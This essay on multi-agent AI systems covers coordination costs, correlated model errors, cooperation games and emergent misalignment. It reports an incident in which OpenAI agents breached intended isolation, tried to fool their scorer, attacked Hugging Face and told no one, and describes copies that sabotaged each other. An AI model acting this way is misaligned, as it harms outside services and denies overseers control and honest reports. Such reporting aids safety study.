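Agents can usefully divide financial analysis because they can search different sources at the same time. A single agent had to search them one after another and didn't cover enough. Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide as well. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and built it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to separate agents, although only the building was necessary. Single agents succeeded at 57% of the planning tasks and independent teams at 17%.

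Coordination used up much of the budget. By Kim and colleagues' measure, it added 58% to the work of independent teams, 285% to that of centralised teams and 515% to that of hybrid teams. Central checking helped contain mistakes, as errors multiplied the wasted work by about 17 in independent teams but by about 4 in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of extra work. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents overall.

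Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern continued, teams would become less useful for a given task as models improved, though people would presumably give the teams harder tasks. The evidence is fairly rough. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best structure for 87% of held-out test cases. They also used only 20 software tasks per combination.

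Outside experiments, customers often pay for more computing when they use more agents. Epoch AI reports that a team of Claude agents did 90% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research tasks, but used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The extra expense may be worthwhile for an urgent or valuable problem, particularly as running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

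*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applied Brooks's question to agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and token use rose both per agent and in total in larger groups. Low token use per agent doesn't guarantee a good application, so eight may not be the best group size for other purposes. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends asking what one more agent adds and what it costs, as an economist might ask about one more employee.

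### Whether newer models coordinate better

Results from more recent models suggest that some of these difficulties are temporary. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to create a fantasy game. Larger groups combined a smaller share of their members' work. With older models, the share fell steeply as groups grew, because agents' changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts by rarely working on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

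Groups did better at a job that needed less cooperation. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could search anywhere, while the solitary agents were told to stay in the core code. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods found more than either did alone.

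Stasser and Titus found that groups of students mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and groups of AIs have the same difficulty. Anthropic gave four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice, and gave individual agents other facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Having the same training didn't let the copies know what their colleagues had just learned, or when to believe a colleague who disagreed with the rest.

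Another of Anthropic's experiments is relevant to Patel's claim about conflicts of interest. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement. The copies had the same abilities and habits because they shared the same weights, but their goals came largely from their instructions. A company of copies could avoid such fights by never giving contradictory orders, but large companies find that difficult.

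### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

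Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to use AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents were often unreliable, so many of the figures are estimates.

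The agents developed a division of labour within days. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others, who often passed parts of it on. Agents named an "owner" for some projects and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. They still duplicated work and sometimes argued.

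Some agents also ran experiments that would probably end their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Other agents recruited them for this, looking for those with little budget left and sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. Human groups often suffer from members who leave the work to others, but the investigators noticed none here.

The group was good at correcting some mistakes. When agents' containers kept restarting unexpectedly, one agent blamed a shortage of memory, but others reported restarts that didn't fit, and the explanation lost support. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. But the agents never corrected the belief behind most of their work. Within hours they had a way to produce passing answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained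 them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents reached some intermediate goals that a lone agent probably couldn't have reached, and some of their experiments needed one agent to fail while another watched. But the agents found no general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

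### A crowd, a firm or a single actor

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as an organisation with a "sprawling hierarchy" and a "new boss". Their division of labour, handover to a successor and vetoes do resemble those of a firm. But the supposed boss sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and only 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It couldn't hire, pay or dismiss anyone, and other coordinators became more important once the attack began.

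In some ways the agents behaved more like a crowd. Among 100 that joined the attack during its busiest hour, only about a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but concluded that it should continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

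Despite their near-unanimity and willingness to sacrifice themselves, the agents were not like a single actor with many bodies, because they had to persuade one another. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher, and gave up the idea when a third objected. The agents also knew different things and argued over how to proceed. The closest human comparison is probably an improvised organisation of volunteers, though few human volunteers would give up their own goals so readily for strangers.

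The agents' similarity may explain part of this, but the incident can't show how much. They also had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, which gives people reasons to cooperate too. The investigators studied only agents that had found the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. To separate the effects, someone would have to compare copies of one model with a mixture of models under the same conditions.

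A conspiracy of 700 people is hard to keep secret because any of them might report it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone outside, and none that did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. This is the clearest contrast with human organisations. The agents were more united in these respects than people usually are, although they could coordinate only by writing to each other. Copies that also pooled their learning through their weights, as Hinton describes, would be closer still to a single actor.

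## Whether many AI systems make an independent crowd

Hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to get past a check that probably didn't exist. The agents that came to believe in the check after the first one added little evidence that it existed, because the agents had read each other's messages and most of them ran on the same model. If hundreds of strangers had each reached the same belief independently, their agreement would have been good evidence.

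A country of geniuses could have the same weakness. Its size would help with jobs that can be split into parts, but many of its decisions would be judgements, such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Adding members improves a judgement only if the members tend to make different mistakes.

### Why pooling judgements works

In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth paid to guess how much the meat of an ox would weigh. The statistician Francis Galton collected 787 of their guesses and found that the middle one was within 1% of the true weight. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, for unrelated reasons, so their errors largely cancelled out.

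The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about votes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, that a group settles by majority vote. It makes two assumptions about the voters:

- *Competence.* Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than half.
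- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right (for odd *n*) is then

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

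Independence matters just as much. Suppose a quarter of the questions are trick questions, and each voter gets 30% of those and 70% of the others right. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 voters will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong. It will therefore be right about 75% of the time, and even a million voters would do no better, whereas 101 independent voters would reach 98%.

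Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of competence and independence are in fundamental tension. In the example, the voters are competent across all the questions together, but their errors aren't independent because they tend to fail on the same questions. On the trick questions alone, their errors are independent, but the voters are no longer competent.

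### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Statisticians can estimate how much a crowd loses when its members share errors. Suppose *n* judges each estimate a quantity, they are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho). If the variance of each judge's error is σ², the variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the crowd is worth:

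m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.7 |

If judges have a correlation of ρ with each other, any number of them are worth at most 1/ρ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand judges are worth fewer than two independent ones, and a million are worth practically no more. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, limits a crowd of any size to the worth of 100 independent judges.

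The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. The voters who fell for trick questions had a correlation of 0.125, so by the formula, any number of them is worth at most eight independent voters. But a majority vote among many of them is about as accurate as one among 11 independent voters.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

People often assume that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

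When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time instead of about 13%. Models agreed more if they shared a company or architecture. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, agreed more than 99% of the time.

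Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after they controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. So as AI models improve, a crowd of them may become less diverse.

The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. It also doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Even people who had never met would often choose the same tempting ones.

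Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula needs. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

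All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs of sentences. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Choosing one model per company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between four and six independent judges on tasks like this. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most people had said, so a mistake most of them made would count as correct. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also have been correct answers. But the correlation was 0.44 on another test, which had fixed answers and on which the panel scored 93%, so human disagreement about the sentences can't explain all of the correlation.

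Shared errors can matter outside tests too. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the rest had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

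### Similar answers and narrower topics

Many questions have no single right answer, and a crowd is useful for these because it offers several. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both produced the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

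Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores lack a proper comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and some vocabulary. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical score was about 0.7, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

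The best-known example comes from Jiang and colleagues, who asked models to write metaphors about time and described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and one to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined this example with newer models and found that 80.5% of 750 answers used the river, while the rest used many different images. They add that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that changing the instructions reliably produced more variety.

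These are good objections to the measurements, but four in five answers using a river is still a lot of similarity. People might be just as predictable, since the river is an old cliché, and neither paper collected answers from people. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did.

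People who use AI may also converge on the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, which identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

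Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together, then comparing how widely samples of papers were spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement between the scientists who built on them. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used AI most where data was plentiful, and that a topic's popularity or funding made almost no difference.

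The study mostly covers older methods and has only preliminary results for language models. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so their narrower range doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Scientists may use AI where it works and study other topics without it. But if AI comes to do most research, a preference for topics with plenty of data could leave important questions unexamined, even if each project is excellent.

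### Pooled forecasts

The best-known evidence that a crowd of models can match a crowd of people comes from forecasting. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve language models questions from a real forecasting tournament and took the median forecast for each question. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that these pooled forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 human forecasters. In an earlier test, GPT-4 alone did no better than answering 50% to every question.

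This shows that models' errors can differ enough for pooling to help. But the tournament had only 31 questions, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), so a test could easily miss a real difference between the two crowds.

Pooling helped less in *ForecastGym* (2026), which used four newer models. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

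| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Middle forecast of the four models | 0.215 |
| Half models, half prediction market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Prediction market alone | 0.176 |

In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the prices serve as forecasts. The pool of models was only about as good as its best member, and the market did slightly better without the models than with them. We can't tell from the scores whether some traders knew things that the models couldn't find or whether the traders as a group judged the same information better.

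Adding a forecaster who makes different errors can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 points. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model reduces the error only to about 9.7 points if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a less accurate forecaster, whose typical error is 12 points, reduces it to about 7.8 if the errors are uncorrelated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same effect in practice. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best pool.

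### Debate between models

Developers can also try to make models disagree by giving them different roles or having them debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested this with 23 small open models on five tasks. Assigning the models different personas reduced their accuracy. Teams of different models did better than single models, but a simple majority vote produced all the benefit. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled (7.6% against 4.0%), but using the same amount of computing to generate more independent answers and take a vote worked at least as well.

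Debate can also make agreement less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered questions and then discussed them. Compared with voting on their first answers, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with two families of models and had no clear effect with a third. But it consistently increased the number of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, so an operator who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled more often after the debate than before it.

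Giving agents different information seems to help more than giving them different personas. The survey of forecasting agents reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. When researchers gave each agent its own part of the evidence, the agents were less likely to conform to the group and made more substantial revisions.

### Societies inside a single model

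A single model may get some of the benefits of debate by itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. On 8,262 problems, their reasoning contained self-questioning, changes of approach and objections to earlier ideas much more often than that of similar models without this training. Another AI divided the reasoning into "voices" with different personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker.

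Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether this conversational style improves reasoning. In a smaller model, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy at an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

They also trained small models on either conversations or monologues that solved the same problems, then rewarded them for correct answers. One model reached 40% accuracy when first trained on conversations, but only about 18% when first trained on monologues. With another model, a version without this initial training eventually caught up with the version trained on conversations, and its output began to include self-questioning even though this was not rewarded.

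These experiments give good evidence that a model can reason better by arguing with itself. But strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work much more often, which may explain part of the gain. The voices also share the same weights, so a sceptical voice can catch a slip in arithmetic but will share anything false the model learned in training.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas build on this study in their essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain didn't understand what his accounts did for the economy, but the system he worked in was more capable than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in groups that form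 and dissolve as needed, and they reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses humanity.

They therefore want people to put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into designing the agents. A court works because its judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. In the same way, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's.

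The history is a good reason to take groups of AIs seriously, but it doesn't rule out a single system improving greatly, because no earlier mind could redesign itself. The proposal for courts and auditors also depends on how different the systems are. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated weaker models' scores. An AI auditor could miss discrimination in the same way if it shared the hiring software's blind spot. James Evans, the essay's first author, also co-wrote the *Nature* study on narrower science, so he knows that AI can reduce variety.

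### Which human differences AI can reproduce

People make different mistakes partly because they have led separate lives. A nurse and an engineer, for example, have learned from different teachers, jobs and failures. A persona can make a model write like either of them, but it doesn't give the model their experience. Companies train their models separately, but on much of the same text. Developers could reduce this overlap by deliberately choosing different training material. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among the nine judges would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, still far fewer than nine.

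People also have different interests. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by saying so, and a defence lawyer has reason to look for facts the prosecutor would rather ignore. Instructions can create some of this opposition between AI systems. Even copies of one model sabotaged each other when Anthropic gave them incompatible tasks. But two opposed copies may still overlook the same fact, and whoever writes their instructions can end their opposition, whereas a human critic may keep objecting after her organisation tells her to stop.

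Local knowledge is the easiest of these differences to reproduce. Copies working in different hospitals will see different patients, and copies in different factories will find different idle machines. Although a million copies answering one question from the same text may be worth fewer than two independent judges, copies in a million workplaces could each report a different fact. But someone has to give them access to those workplaces, and much of what people there know is not recorded. The copies would also have to use what their colleagues report, which most groups failed to do in Anthropic's test of scattered information.

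## Whether greater intelligence brings better conduct

A country of human geniuses sounds like a safe neighbour, partly because people tend to think of brilliant scientists as harmless. Many reassuring comparisons rest on an unstated premise that abler people are on average no more dangerous than others and often more cooperative. The economist Garett Jones defended a version of this premise in an article headlined *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*. Baumol's barons show that talented people will do harm when they are rewarded for it, but the premise is about whether ability itself makes people treat each other better. Even if it does, we need to know why before we can expect the same of machines.

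### Intelligence and cooperation among people

Economists often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 7 and the other earns 2. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

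Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, and your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for good. The game lasts four rounds on average, so you can expect 20 points if you always cooperate. If you defect from the start, you can expect 7 points in the first round and 3 in each of the next three, or 16 in total. If the chance of another round is only 50%, you can expect 10 points either way.

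In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos sorted people into high-scoring and low-scoring groups using Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns in shapes, and had the members of each group play games of this kind with one another. An earlier version, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), reported that both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but that with experience the high scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation among the low scorers declined.

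The blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015) quotes estimates of the strategies people used. More than half of the low scorers always defected, but almost none of the high scorers did. About 67% of the high scorers and 45% of the low scorers used one of two strategies that begin by cooperating and punish defection.

When the game was likely to end sooner, however, the two groups cooperated equally often. The high scorers therefore seem to have been better at recognising when cooperation would benefit them later, rather than simply nicer. Proto and colleagues also compared groups that differed in agreeableness and conscientiousness, and found that these traits affected cooperation only temporarily.

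In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) found a similar pattern in older experiments. He combined every study he could find of the repeated prisoner's dilemma run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average SAT score. Jones recorded whether each school was private and whether students played for cash, but schools with high scores differ from others in many other ways, and a school's average doesn't show which students cooperated. The experiment by Proto and colleagues is better evidence because they tested the players themselves.

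Intelligence doesn't help cooperation in every setting. Another laboratory study, *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, found that more intelligent players cooperated less when they played only once and had no future cooperation to protect. Telling players about each other's ability can also harm cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that more able players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. An AI system that knew it was far more able than the people it dealt with might have a similar reason to distrust them.

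Intelligence also helps people to cheat. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes a passage arguing that defection may benefit more from intelligence than cooperation does, because defection requires trickery. He considers Jones's results the main answer to this argument. They are a good answer for repeated games with simple choices, but players in those games have little opportunity to deceive anyone.

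Another limit of all these studies, which the forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* pointed out, is that their subjects were human. Low and high scorers had roughly the same range of motives. An AI might understand the long-term benefits of cooperation but still have different aims, or be strong enough not to need a partner.

### Reasoning models that cooperated less

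Researchers have since given similar games to AI models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In one test, a public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a common project, which doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the four players. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points. But each contributor gets back only 50 points from their own 100, so anyone can gain by keeping their points while the others contribute.

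The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single games.

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps also reduced its contributions from 96% to 33%. Li and Shirado suggest that developers borrowed some reasoning methods from programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but they did not test this explanation.

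These results don't contradict the human pattern, because the games were played only once and intelligent people may also defect more in such games. Claude's small decline shows that step-by-step reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Li and Shirado had not told the models how many rounds they would play, so o1 had less reason to invest in the future than the people in Proto and colleagues' experiment. Still, each new round showed that the game was continuing, and copies of o1 never came to cooperate much with each other.

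*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 18.7, and three other ordinary models contributed about 14 or 15. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

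Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't naturally lead to cooperation, but their data don't show that more reasoning steadily reduces it. When they raised the reasoning effort of another model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run, so the increase may be due to chance, but it goes against the paper's title. People enforced cooperation mostly by punishing those who contributed little, whereas all the models preferred rewards.

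### What later studies found

Studies published in 2026 found more mixed results. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners, some generous and others designed to exploit anyone who cooperated. The reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 52–57% of the time, compared with 43–57% for three older models without reasoning.

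The newer models also distinguished better between partners, cooperating with generous ones 91% of the time and with exploitative ones 18% of the time. In a second game, where cooperating was always the best choice even for a selfish player, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. This resembles the human result, in which abler players were better at telling when cooperation was to their advantage. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models differ from the older ones in much more than reasoning, including their size and training data.

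The models behaved differently in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, and sometimes cooperated if its partner didn't. All three understood the game, so a difference in ability can't easily explain their different choices.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models playing 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations,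 while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for the leading models. These models also played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other, so differences in opponents may explain part of the gap.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the copies cooperated less when they could see more of the history. One model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% when it saw the last two rounds to 21% when it saw the last 80. Turning off step-by-step reasoning often made the decline smaller. But retraining a small model on examples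 of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from one game, improved cooperation in all four.

Models can also fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that required information from each other, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what was possible, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the researchers automated the requests, so that the models only had to share what they had, o3 and o3-mini did about equally badly, so the weaker model wasn't clearly more willing to help. Across the eight models tested, general ability barely correlated with results (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

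### Intelligence and final goals

Long before these experiments, Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A mind could use these skills to cure diseases or to make paperclips.

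He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers argue that anyone rational enough would recognise moral truths and want to act on them. Bostrom replied that this could be true without making a superintelligence safe. If full rationality includes being moved by moral reasons, a machine could lack that part and still be extremely good at planning.

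The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show which goals an actual AI is likely to have. A newborn could learn any human language, but nearly all children learn the language of the people around them. Similarly, an AI's goals will depend on how people make it, and developers don't choose goals at random. The thesis does refute the argument that a machine will be good simply because it is clever, so anyone who expects good conduct from an AI has to identify something in its training that would produce that conduct.

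### Characters learned from human writing

One candidate is the human writing that language models learn from. In *The persona selection model* (2026), Anthropic argues that an AI assistant is best understood as a character. To predict text, a model has to learn how people of many kinds, real and fictional, think and behave. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. This would explain why Claude once told Anthropic staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic isn't sure how complete this account is, or whether it will still hold as developers do more of this further training.

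If the account is right, the link between ability and cooperation in humans could carry over to machines. In much of what people write, skilled professionals also keep their promises and care about their clients. A model that learns to play an excellent doctor may therefore learn the doctor's concern for patients along with her knowledge.

But human writing is also full of brilliant criminals, flattering courtiers and ambitious generals, and many stories about AI end with the machine turning on its makers. A model could learn any of these characters as well as it learns good ones. A humanlike model therefore won't necessarily behave well. Its conduct depends on which human traits training brings out, and developers may bring out the wrong ones by accident.

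### How one bad habit can spread

Jan Betley and colleagues produced such an accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, the retrained model wrote that AI should enslave humans.

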